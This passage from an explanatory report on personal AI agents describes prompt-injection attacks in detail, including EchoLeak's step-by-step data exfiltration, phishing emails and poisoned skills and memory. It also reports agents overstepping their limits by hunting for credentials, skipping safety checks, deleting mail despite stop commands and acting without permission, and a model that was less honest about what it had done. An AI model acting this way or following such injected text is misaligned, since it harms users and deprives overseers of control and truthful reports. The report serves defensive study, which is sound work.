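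The three conditions cover only data theft. An attacker who wants the agent to delete files or order goods only needs the agent to read the attacker's text and be able to take that action. The agent doesn't need access to private data or a way to send it out.

### EchoLeak: from an incoming email to leaked data

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's email, files and chats. Researchers at the security company Aim Labs discovered that a single email could make it leak this material without the recipient clicking on anything. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, analyse the flaw. In outline, the data moved like this:

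1. The attacker emailed an employee. The message contained text meant for Copilot, and Microsoft's filter for such text failed to recognise it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot a question about work. Copilot searched for relevant material and placed the attacker's email in the model's context together with internal documents.
3. The model followed the email's instructions and picked out private information from the context.
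4. It put this information into the web address of an image in its answer. A second filter, which removed links to outside sites, missed it.
5. The employee's app loaded the image automatically. The request passed through a Microsoft service that the app's security rules allowed, and it delivered the information to the attacker.

Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025, and Microsoft finished the patch in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* reported that customers didn't need to do anything and that there was no evidence anyone had used the flaw maliciously.

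Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products, which sends out stolen data when the user clicks a link. EchoLeak removed the need for a click by using an image that loaded automatically. Microsoft had a filter for incoming text, a filter for outgoing links and a list of permitted servers, and the attack exploited a gap in each. The patch closed this route, but Copilot still has to read outside mail and internal files to do its job, and these are two of the three conditions for the attack.

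### Three studies of OpenClaw

Much of the security research on personal agents has focused on OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own machines. In February 2026, Wang, Xu and colleagues introduced a test, the Personalized Agent Security Bench (PASB), in *From Assistant to Double Agent*. They collected 131 skills, which are add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. They chose skills that could do serious damage if misused, such as sending email, moving money or resetting passwords. In each trial, the user made a harmless request, and the result of the agent's first tool call contained a planted instruction. The attack succeeded if the agent then called the skill the attacker wanted.

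The strongest attack combined several techniques and succeeded in 53% to 67% of trials, depending on the model. Putting special markers around outside text lowered this to 26% to 34%. A "sandwich" defence, which repeats the user's task after the outside text, lowered it to 17% to 22%. These defences are worth having because they add almost no overhead, but an attacker who succeeds once in five attempts can keep sending emails until one works.

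The test covered only Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o-mini, all from 2024, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026. They are more relevant to people who run OpenClaw on a small or cheap model, as its design allows.

*Phishing for Lobsters* (2026), by the security company Varonis, tested two newer models, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Varonis connected an OpenClaw agent to a Gmail inbox of realistic but fake business data, then sent four phishing emails to the inbox. It ran each test once with ordinary work instructions and once with an added warning to beware of phishing and check who sent each email.

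| Email | Ordinary instructions | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| "Dan", a team lead, urgently needs access to a system | Agent sent passwords and access keys | Agent sent passwords and access keys |
| A colleague working from home wants the latest customer list | Agent sent records of 247 customers | Agent sent records of 247 customers |
| A gift card offer links to a fake site | Agent opened the site and entered invented details before stopping | Agent refused |
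| A fake timesheet app asks for access to the Google account | Agent inspected the site and refused | Agent inspected the site and refused |

The agent recognised suspicious websites but failed to check who was asking for information. Dan's email came from an outside Gmail address, which should have been a strong clue. Varonis calls this agent phishing rather than prompt injection because the emails made plausible requests and contained no hidden commands. A filter that looks for disguised instructions would therefore have found little in either message. For an agent whose job is to answer email, the difference between the two kinds of attack is small.

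Four staged emails are enough to show that such failures happen, but not how often. Varonis describes the fixes that worked as "architectural rather than prompt-based", yet its first recommendation is the written warning, which failed in both serious cases. Its other suggestions are stronger. The agent should need a person's approval before it writes to a new address, and an email from an unknown sender should not trigger a task with access to the whole company's files.

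In October, *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examined what OpenClaw's users and developers had reported. The researchers searched more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and 358 issues tagged as security-related on GitHub, where OpenClaw's developers track problems. They checked these by hand, kept 162 posts and 180 issues, and labelled the 521 weaknesses they found using a standard catalogue of software flaws.

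Problems with access, such as weak sign-in or excessive permissions, made up 35% of the labels. Exposure of sensitive data made up 18%, and injection, which includes ordinary failures to check input as well as prompt injection, made up 17%. The labels describe public complaints, which Akhond and colleagues did not test as working attacks, so the percentages can't show how likely a given user is to suffer one. The complaints do suggest that many OpenClaw installations had basic faults that would make a successful injection worse. One user complained that the agent had begun sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission.

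### How many skills are malicious?

A skill is mainly a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent loads when it seems useful for a task. A skill's author can influence the agent much as the sender of an email can, except that the user has chosen to install the skill. An OpenClaw skill also receives the agent's permissions, which may include access to files, passwords and messaging accounts. In February 2026, anyone with a text file and a week-old GitHub account could publish a skill on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, according to the security company Snyk (2026).

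Snyk's audit is the source of the widely repeated figure that 13.4% of skills have critical security flaws. The company scanned 3,984 skills, and its software flagged 534 for at least one of three critical problems: prompt injection, malicious code or a suspicious download. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues' technical account of the audit, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, gives separate rates for these problems on ClawHub of 2.6%, 5.3% and 10.9%. The 13.4% figure is consistent with them, because one skill can have several problems, so the combined rate must fall between 10.9% and 18.8%.

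The scanners flagged 13.4% of skills, but people confirmed only 76, or 1.9%, as malicious. Snyk's headline is further off, with "1467 Malicious Payloads" and prompt injection in 36% of skills. The 1,467 figure is the number of skills with any kind of security flaw, such as careless handling of a password. Snyk's announcement also puts the share of ClawHub skills that contain exposed passwords or keys at 10.9%, while the technical account puts it at 0.7%. A copying error seems likely, since 10.9% is also the announcement's figure for suspicious downloads.

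The scanners' accuracy is hard to judge. They flagged none of the 100 most popular skills on another marketplace, skills.sh, for critical problems, which is reassuring about well-known skills but is little evidence about obscure ones. They also caught every confirmed malicious skill, but the researchers found those skills by checking what the scanners had flagged, so any the scanners missed would not be counted.

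Whether a skill is flagged depends heavily on the scanner. In a larger study, *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues compared three scanners on 67,453 skills that were public on 31 May 2026. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 82% were flagged by only one. ClawHub's automated review, which uses a language model to weigh the scanners' results, judged 206 skills (0.3%) malicious and another 25,504 (38%) suspicious. Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and the chipmaker NVIDIA, warn that these verdicts are not human-checked facts. They also cite an earlier audit by Koi Research that found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (12%).

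These audits covered different dates and used different definitions, so the decline from 12% to 0.3% does not prove that ClawHub became safer. The evidence indicates that dozens to hundreds of skills were malicious and that many more gave an agent risky powers for legitimate reasons.

A review of a skill before publication can also miss later changes. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents, that regularly downloads new instructions from a server. Whoever controls that server can change what all the connected agents do without publishing a new version for review.

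### How planted text persists in memory

An agent with memory can keep following planted text after the original is gone. It might read a web page, save a false detail about the user's preferences, and load that detail weeks later during an unrelated task. By then, the detail may look like something the user said. Deleting the original page or email does not remove the copy in memory, and unless the agent records where each memory came from, the user may be unable to tell which ones to delete.

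Memory poisoning is an attack that alters what an agent stores in its long-term memory. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body for AI companies, warns that it can change an agent's behaviour gradually and in ways that are hard to detect. In the PASB tests, attackers tried to replace a chosen entry in OpenClaw's long-term memory, and Wang and colleagues checked the files to see if it had changed. The attacks succeeded in 60% to 72% of cases without a defence and in 17% to 20% with the best one. These attacks arrived through the user's own messages, however, and the same instructions in a stranger's email might succeed less often.

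A malicious skill can act more directly by editing the memory files itself. Snyk advises people who have installed suspicious skills to inspect those files as well as change their passwords. Removing the skill alone could leave its instructions in them.

### Training and filters

Developers can train a model to resist instructions in outside text, or add a filter, usually a second model, that looks for attacks. Neither guarantees protection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) notes that such defences remain vulnerable to attackers who adapt to them, and the EchoLeak attack got past a filter built to catch attacks of this kind. The advantage of both approaches is that the agent can still do almost any task, except for harmless ones blocked by mistake.

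Even so, training has made a large difference. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in October in a system where one agent coordinates several specialists. Each model faced 949 attacks with no protection beyond its own resistance.

| Model | Harmless tasks completed when not under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 36.1% |
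| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 24.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 2.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 69.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 0.0% |

A low rate of successful attacks can have more than one cause. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed most ordinary tasks, so it may also have been too weak to carry out the attacker's tasks. Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the set-up as a security test. GPT-5.5's result is the most convincing because it completed the most tasks and fell for none of the attacks. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that the attacks came from an existing collection, and that large trials with adaptive attackers have succeeded against every leading model tested.

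Even a low success rate matters when attempts take little effort. If each email had an independent 1.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would have a 78% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.985¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.78). Real attempts are not independent. A model that resists one email will probably resist a similar one, but an attacker can also learn from failures. This is why Willison considers filters that catch 95% of attacks inadequate by the standards of web security.

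### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, assumes that the model will sometimes follow hostile text and limits what can happen when it does. It builds on an earlier proposal by Willison to divide the work between two models. For the dinner with Ana, it would work roughly like this:

1. A planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but none of Ana's messages. It writes a short program: find Ana's latest message, extract a time and any dietary needs, search for a table, book it and write to Ana.
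2. A separate program, the interpreter, runs this plan and makes the tool calls.
3. When the plan needs something from Ana's message, the interpreter gives the text to a reading model, which has no tools. That model returns only the requested details.
4. The interpreter labels each detail with its source and with who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against security rules.

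If an attacker had taken over Ana's account and sent an order to forward the user's bank statements, the model that reads the message could not carry it out, and the plan would contain no such step. This holds however the attacker words the message. GAAP, the system that tracks where private data goes, also has the model plan before the data arrives.

The attacker can still supply false details, such as the wrong time or restaurant, and can influence which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows. The security rules also have to be good. If the user has told the agent to send colleagues the files they ask for, sending the customer list to someone posing as a colleague is part of the plan, and only a rule limiting who can receive the list would prevent it.

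CaMeL performs well in tests. *CapLite* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports that 20 of 13,935 attacks (0.14%) got past CaMeL and none got past CapLite. Three less restrictive defences let through between 214 and 676 attacks, but they completed more of the users' tasks while under attack, 35% to 41% compared with about 29% for CapLite and CaMeL. These completion rates are low partly because the tests used small models. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested defences against both fixed and newly generated attacks, and CaMeL kept the success rate of each below 10%. However, the new attacks were not always stronger than the fixed ones, so this is only a mild test of how CaMeL handles attackers who adapt.

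CaMeL makes agents considerably less useful. On 112 professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Part of the difficulty, as with GAAP, is that the agent has to plan ahead. CaMeL is particularly ill-suited to requests like "do what the landlord's email asks", where the plan depends on text that the planner is not allowed to read. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 41 defences, concludes that most cannot support such tasks.

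Screen automation adds to the cost because web pages change and may contain fake buttons. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the method to 17 computer tasks and found that the models produced about 35 times as much text with it as without it. Extra checks for fake screen elements raised the cost from $5.40 to as much as $18.37.

The guarantee can also fail when one agent delegates to another, as Grok Bot's "chief of staff" does to its specialists. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each of three agents separately with CaMeL. The first read a database that contained a planted instruction. The second summarised the result and included it in a request for the third to send a message. The third treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it followed the planted instruction and emailed private data to an outsider.

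The researchers fixed this by sending trusted instructions and outside data through separate channels and keeping the labels attached. In their main test, the average attack rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and zero with the new version. On the professional tasks, the new version lowered the completion rate by a further 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models. Better models may therefore make this kind of protection more practical, even though it doesn't rely on their judgement.

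### Meta's rule of two

A simpler approach is to keep dangerous abilities apart. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that, until developers can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

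Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an agent that needs all three properties for a task should work under supervision, for example by asking a person to approve its actions (Blockchain.News, *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*). The rule resembles Willison's conditions, but its third property also includes actions such as deleting a file.

When software enforces the rule, it blocks the complete path from a stranger's text through private data to an outside recipient, however cleverly the text is written. But an agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, an agent with no private data could follow instructions on a hostile web page and post something offensive in public. A diagram reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) therefore overstates the protection when it labels all three pairs "Safe".

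The rule is also hard to apply to personal agents. The dinner task needs Ana's message, the user's calendar and the ability to reply, so it has all three properties. The Frontier Model Forum suggests partial versions for email, such as reading only messages from trusted senders or writing only to approved recipients. Those limits would suit an agent that deals with family and close colleagues, but not one that handles enquiries from new customers. Asking the user for approval keeps the agent more useful, but the Forum warns that if people click through the requests, approval may give only an illusion of oversight.

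Memory creates another gap in the rule. In one session, an agent could read a hostile page and save a note from it. In the next, it could open the user's mail and send messages, with the note as the only outside text in its context. Each session seems to follow the rule unless the software treats the note as untrusted input. A careful implementation would therefore have to record where each memory came from.

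### Isolation

Isolation means running the agent in an environment that limits which files, accounts and servers it can reach. An injected instruction, however it is worded, cannot give the agent access to a file that the environment keeps out. But isolation does not protect anything inside the environment. Muse's virtual machine, for instance, holds the user's credentials as well as the agent.

Some agents have a "logged out" mode for browsing the web without the user's accounts. This works well for comparing hotels but not for changing a booking. Other systems restrict where the agent can send requests. The Forum describes one that lets agents automatically open only web addresses that are already publicly indexed, because an attacker's address containing stolen data would be new. The agent may therefore also refuse legitimate private links, such as an invitation to view a document.

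Attackers who can't break such a barrier can look for a permitted service that will pass the data on, as the EchoLeak attack did with a Microsoft server. A shorter list of allowed destinations is easier to check for such services, but each app the user connects may lengthen it.

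## How agents take actions their users did not want

An agent can do harm even when none of the messages it reads are malicious. The user's request may be ambiguous, or the agent may lose track of a limit the user set earlier in a long task. The agent may also exceed its authority in order to finish the job, and an automation may keep running after the user no longer needs it. These causes call for different remedies. A clarifying question can resolve an ambiguous request, but it won't stop a scheduled task that the user has forgotten.

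### Ambiguous requests

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents involving its agents. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) describes two that began with ordinary requests to Claude Code, the company's programming agent. One user asked it to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a software project). The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, but the agent issued a command to delete branches from the shared server. Another user said "cancel my job". The agent looked through the running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else.

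Personal requests can be ambiguous. "Clear out my inbox" could mean archiving or deleting, and "tell Ana I can't make it" requires the agent to work out which Ana and which event the user means. A friend would fill these gaps from shared experience and would check first if a wrong guess could cause serious problems. An agent tends to act on the most likely interpretation, which is usually right.

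Agents also make mistakes when the request is clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents, mostly programming agents, misusing files. In 76 reports the model pursued the wrong goal, for example by deleting files that the user had asked it to archive. In 50 it went further than the user had asked. In another 27 it used tools incorrectly. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home folder instead, because the computer treats that character as shorthand for the folder. People are more likely to report disasters than near misses, so the reports show what kinds of failure occur but not how often.

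An agent can reduce ambiguity by asking users what they want, but only if it recognises that it is guessing. According to a summary from CFA UK, an association of investment professionals, a February 2026 study by Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

### The deletion of Summer Yue's email

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent deleted email belonging to Summer Yue, who works at Meta on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent had worked well for weeks in a small trial inbox. Yue then had it work on her real inbox. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to".

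The real inbox was much larger, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long task nears that limit, the agent's software replaces earlier material with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue explained that her instruction was lost during compaction. The agent still had the goal of tidying the inbox, but not the condition she had attached to it.

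At 6 pm Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it to stop three times, but it kept issuing commands to throw away old messages. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. It is unclear whether the model received her instructions and ignored them, or the program held them back until the model finished its current work.

Goldman reports that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, but the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. The commands in Yue's screenshot targeted everything older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep, so the agent probably did not delete the entire inbox. The commands moved messages to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps them for 30 days, so Yue may have been able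 to recover many of them.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but testing the agent on an unimportant inbox first was sensible. That inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so no amount of testing there would have revealed the fault.

Other users have had the same problem. Compaction removed an instruction in 28 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 38 reports, some of them the same ones, the model ignored an instruction that was still in its context. The researchers argue that a better model alone cannot solve the problem of lost instructions, because it cannot follow text that is no longer in its context. A better model might write summaries that preserve such instructions, but it is more dependable for the program to store a rule such as "ask first" outside the model's context and check it before each deletion.

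### Going beyond the user's authority

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that an agent can stay within its permissions and still do more than the user intended. Shane Mac's bot, for instance, had permission to read the bank account and to write in Slack.

Anthropic calls an agent "overeager" when it correctly identifies the user's goal but takes steps the user would not approve. One of the company's agents met a sign-in error and began searching the computer for other credentials. Another failed a safety check before releasing software and tried again with an option that skips the check. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a third case, in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish the same report on a public website, but an automated check blocked it.

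These agents were looking for another way after a step had failed, which is much of what makes agents useful. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents do the same after a user refuses permission, so refusing only one method may achieve little. In 77 of the file reports, rules for the agent's built-in file tools did not apply to commands it ran directly on the computer, so an agent forbidden to open a file could read it with a command instead. A rule that forbids a result, such as "this report must not leave the company", blocks more methods but is harder for software to enforce.

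This problem contributed to OpenAI's decision to scrap the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's story, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, on two ways the model was worse than its predecessor. It would push ahead with a task without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. It was also less honest about what it had and had not done. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*.

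These faults are worse together because a user who relies on the agent's report may never learn about the extra steps. GPT-6.1 Astra was also better than earlier OpenAI models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but it was no more restrained. Its greater ability probably gave it more ways to continue when it should have stopped.

### Automations that outlive their purpose

An agent can follow a clear instruction correctly and still do something its user no longer wants. For example, a user might tell an agent to forward every invoice to an accountant. If the user changes accountants a year later but forgets about the automation, the agent will keep sending financial records to the old one.

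*Toward Personal Intelligence Through Cooperative Observation* (Talebirad, Redman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on personal AI, notes that people's goals and preferences change over time, and that someone may approve an action and later judge it differently. A saved rule records only the earlier judgement.

Delays can cause a smaller version of this problem. In February, Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, did not run scheduled tasks while the user's computer was asleep. It ran them when the computer woke up, according to instructions quoted by Willison (2026). That is convenient for a weekly summary, but a message wishing someone luck in a morning interview could arrive in the evening.

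Documented cases of agents running automations that users no longer want are harder to find than cases of deleted files, perhaps because nothing visibly breaks. A fairly simple remedy is for agent providers to list all running automations in one place and give each an end date. Before that date, the agent should ask the user whether to continue, because silently stopping a rent payment could be worse than letting it run.

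### How small error rates add up

Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a day and each has a 0.5% chance of being something the user did not want. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a day is:

1 − (1 − 0.005)⁴⁰ = 1 − 0.995⁴⁰ ≈ 18%

A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors lowers the error rate to 0.1% per action and the daily chance of at least one unwanted action to 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 4%. Over 30 days, that chance is still about 70%, compared with more than 99% without a reviewer. These numbers are illustrative.

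Real errors are not independent. When Yue's agent lost its instruction, that one fault caused a series of deletions. If errors cluster like this while the average rate stays the same, there will be fewer bad days, but each will be worse. A reviewer's oversights cluster too, since someone who misjudges one request will probably misjudge the next one like it.

Long tasks are especially vulnerable to errors because later steps depend on earlier ones. Shyamal Anadkat, a former OpenAI engineer, told Goldman that a system with 95% accuracy per step "becomes chaotic" over 20 steps. If errors were independent, it would get all 20 steps right only 36% of the time. This estimate is pessimistic because agents notice and fix some of their mistakes.

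### What approval prompts show and omit

An approval prompt usually shows the next action, such as the text of an email or a command, but often not all of its effects. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a routine command to build a program. If one of the program's components is malicious, the same command can read the user's private login key without any change to the prompt. Similarly, a personal agent might ask, "Move 214 messages to the trash?" without showing that one of them contains a lease.

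*Let the Agent Do It?* warns that more transparency may not make oversight easier. Few people would read a list of all 214 messages. The study suggests showing whether the user could recover from the action. Moving messages to the trash would then look different from deleting them permanently.

The options in a permission request also affect how much control users keep. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes a version of the company's browser agent that lets the user allow an action once, allow everything on that website or refuse. Allowing everything stops the interruptions, but it turns a decision about one action into a lasting permission. Even then, the agent has to ask before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants another program access.

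### How people respond to many prompts

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on Claude Code, whose users are mostly programmers.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts approved, March 2026 | 93% |
| Permission prompts approved, August 2026 | 97% |
| Proposed plans rejected, August 2026 | 39% |
| New users' sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% |
| Experienced users' sessions with full automatic approval | Over 40% |
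| Users who had ever bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for commands | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that began with prompts bypassed | 25% |

The two figures comparing new and experienced users come from the February study. According to The Decoder, the experienced users had roughly 750 sessions each. They also interrupted the agent more often than beginners did, so some had replaced step-by-step approval with looser supervision.

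Most prompts concern safe actions and deserve approval, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. Users reject enough plans to suggest that they exercise judgement when the agent presents a meaningful choice, though they may reject a plan because it is poor rather than dangerous. *Let the Agent Do It?* adds that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so an agent should not treat it as evidence of growing trust.

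Anthropic tested people's attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check that uses a second model to review each action blocked 89% of the same commands. In the illustrative calculation, a reviewer as inattentive as these testers would lower the daily chance of an error only from 18% to about 16%.

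The testers had none of their own files at stake, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that run without interruptions. A study of everyday tasks had more favorable results for human supervision. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without professional software experience to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested.

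People asked to approve each action individually let about 40% of those seven actions go ahead. With an automated reviewer, about 46% went ahead. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and let through about 60%.

The rules did little because participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 they set, so they still had to make most decisions during the task. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group. Yan compares whole designs, so we cannot tell why these participants approved more than those who had no rules. But letting users write their own rules does not guarantee control.

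People did far better in Yan's study than in Anthropic's, though the two studies used different tasks and kinds of error. Yan's participants saw at most 18 prompts about familiar matters, while Anthropic's testers saw long series of technical commands. Short sessions and plain language may explain part of the difference.

### The case for fewer prompts and for more

Unnecessary prompts use up attention that users may need for important ones. People who tire of prompts may also turn them off, which leaves them less protected than a selective system would. Anthropic gives these reasons for its August change, which made automated checks the default in Claude Code on most individual and team plans. In October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

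It also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated checks. But users generally chose their own mode and may have chosen differently for different kinds of work. Willison accepts that automated checks are better than constant requests for approval, but points out that the check in the main experiment missed 11% of dangerous commands.

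The check did somewhat worse in an earlier test on 52 overeager actions from real sessions, missing 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic concedes that the change is arguably worse for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The case for asking the user first is stronger for personal agents, because the user often knows things that appear in no connected account. An automated check can detect a dangerous command, but it may have no way to tell that the user and a cousin no longer speak. Anthropic advises users of its browser agent to watch closely or return to manual approval when a task involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly uses automated checks for all his own programming but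 reviews the agent's work himself when it affects other teams.

A reasonable compromise is to have software check routine actions and ask the user to approve only actions that affect other people or are hard to undo.

### Which actions can be undone

Actions fall roughly into four groups according to what it takes to undo them.

| Who can undo it | Examples | Suitable control |
|---|---|---|
| The user, at any time | Archiving an email, adding a private calendar entry | A log and an undo button |
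| The user, for a limited time | Moving a file to the trash | A notice before the time runs out |
| Someone else, if they agree | Buying goods, booking a table | Approval and a spending limit |
| Nobody | Sending a message that someone reads, disclosing a secret | A draft that the user sends |

The same action can be easy or hard to undo, depending on the circumstances. A user can delete a private calendar entry without notifying anyone, but if the agent has invited twelve people, deleting it sends out twelve cancellations. Backups make a deleted file easier to restore. Among the file reports where the outcome was known, Zhong and colleagues found that 40% of the harm was permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair and 31% was easy to fix.

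Darwin AI reports that 0.8% of agents' actions in Anthropic's February study were irreversible. Nearly half of the activity was software development, where undoing changes is routine. The share of irreversible actions is likely to be higher for personal agents, which send messages and make purchases. In the dinner example, two of the nine calls were messages to Ana.

Revoking a grant does not undo what the agent has already done, such as sending emails or deleting files. The service stops accepting the agent's credentials, although an access token already in use may work until it expires if the service doesn't check for revocation. Revocation can also make repairs harder. If an agent has moved 500 messages into the wrong folders, having it move them back may be quickest, but it needs access to do that. The safest course is usually to stop the agent, save a list of what it changed, and then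 decide whether to revoke.

An agent may still be able to reach a mailbox after the user revokes its connector. If the agent can use a browser that is signed in to the same mailbox, the user has to sign out there too.

### Stop controls, delays, limits and drafts

Yue tried to stop the agent by sending chat messages, which depended on the same system that had already lost an instruction. A proper stop control acts on the program running the agent. It ends the loop, cancels any calls still waiting and stops other agents working on the same task. It should also work from a phone and pause scheduled tasks so that the agent doesn't restart.

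Users cannot rely on an agent to notice that it should stop. In 68% of the file reports that recorded the agent's reaction, it carried on as though nothing had gone wrong. Automatic limits help. Claude Code, for example, stops and returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. A limit on deletions per hour would have restrained Yue's agent whatever its context contained.

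Delaying an agent's action gives the user time to use the stop control. Gmail can hold an outgoing message for up to 30 seconds, which is long enough for someone who has just pressed "send" but not for someone whose agent is working overnight. A longer delay would suit a newsletter, but if the agent is booking a restaurant, the last table could be gone before the booking goes through.

Spending limits cap the damage without requiring the user to watch the agent. They need to cover total spending as well as single purchases, since a $50 limit per purchase still allows 20 purchases of $49. The bank or card company should enforce them, because a limit written in the agent's instructions can be lost during compaction. Some providers forbid certain actions altogether. Anthropic bars Claude in Chrome from making purchases and permanently deleting files or emails, even if the user allows it. This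 prevents some of the worst mistakes, but it would also stop the agent from paying the deposit for dinner with Ana.

Drafts let the agent do most of the work while the user takes the final step. Zhong and colleagues applied this to files with YoloFS, which sets the agent's changes aside until the user accepts them and keeps earlier versions so that the agent can undo its own mistakes. Agents found and reversed hidden damage in eight of 11 tests. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents with YoloFS succeeded as often as without it (99%) and needed less input from the user.

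Reviewing an agent's changes once at the end is easier than reviewing them dozens of times along the way, but a user who accepts a large batch without reading it gains little. This method also works only while the changes remain under the user's control. An agent can leave an email as a draft for the user to check, but it cannot hold back a real conversation with a restaurant for review.

### What developers prioritise

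Most of these controls exist only if developers build them. For *The Perils of Agency* (June 2026), Lee, He and colleagues interviewed 35 IBM developers who had worked on risks in agents for users. When ranking risks, 14 considered the quality of the agent's work, 13 whether people would adopt the product, 12 the severity of failures after launch and 11 legal compliance.

Developers paid less attention to harms that did not threaten the product, including the loss of users' privacy and people's jobs. One made personal data a priority because clients worried about it. Another put off addressing the risk that an agent might exploit users' trust because it was "much longer along the road map". Twenty-two developers described the engineering work that safeguards required, and 15 said they had limited responsibility for risks that arose in other teams' components or outside their own role.

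Each developer also described how their team handled one risk. Fourteen validated the agent's work in some way, seven required people to confirm or revise actions, and three set time limits. Because each discussed only one risk, these counts don't show how many products lack a given control. Some developers let users undo the agent's actions, but others pointed out that this was not always possible.

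Seventeen developers worried that the controls were inconsistent, often because they relied on another language model. One called such a check "another point of failure". Many safeguards also made the agents less capable, and 12 developers described having to trade safety against performance. One said that an agent becomes less valuable the more its tools are limited.

All 35 worked for one company and already had experience with these risks, so developers elsewhere may do less. The priorities they described favour preventing failures that customers notice, such as a deleted inbox. Ana is not the customer, and sharing her medical details unnecessarily with a restaurant is less likely to cause a complaint.

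## Why it is hard to establish what an agent did

Users who want to undo an agent's mistake first have to find out what it did. An agent's action record is the stored evidence of what it read, decided and did, and on whose authority. Finding out what happened can be difficult even when nobody is hiding anything, because different companies hold parts of this record and each deletes its part on its own schedule.

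### Five questions and who can answer them

A complaint about an agent usually raises five questions, and no single party can answer them all.

| Question | Evidence | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | The message, payment or deleted file, with the time | The service where it happened |
| Which agent did it? | An identifier for the agent and its version | The agent provider; the service may know only which company's app made the request |
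| On whose authority? | The grant, the user's instruction and any approval | The service has the grant, and the agent provider has the rest |
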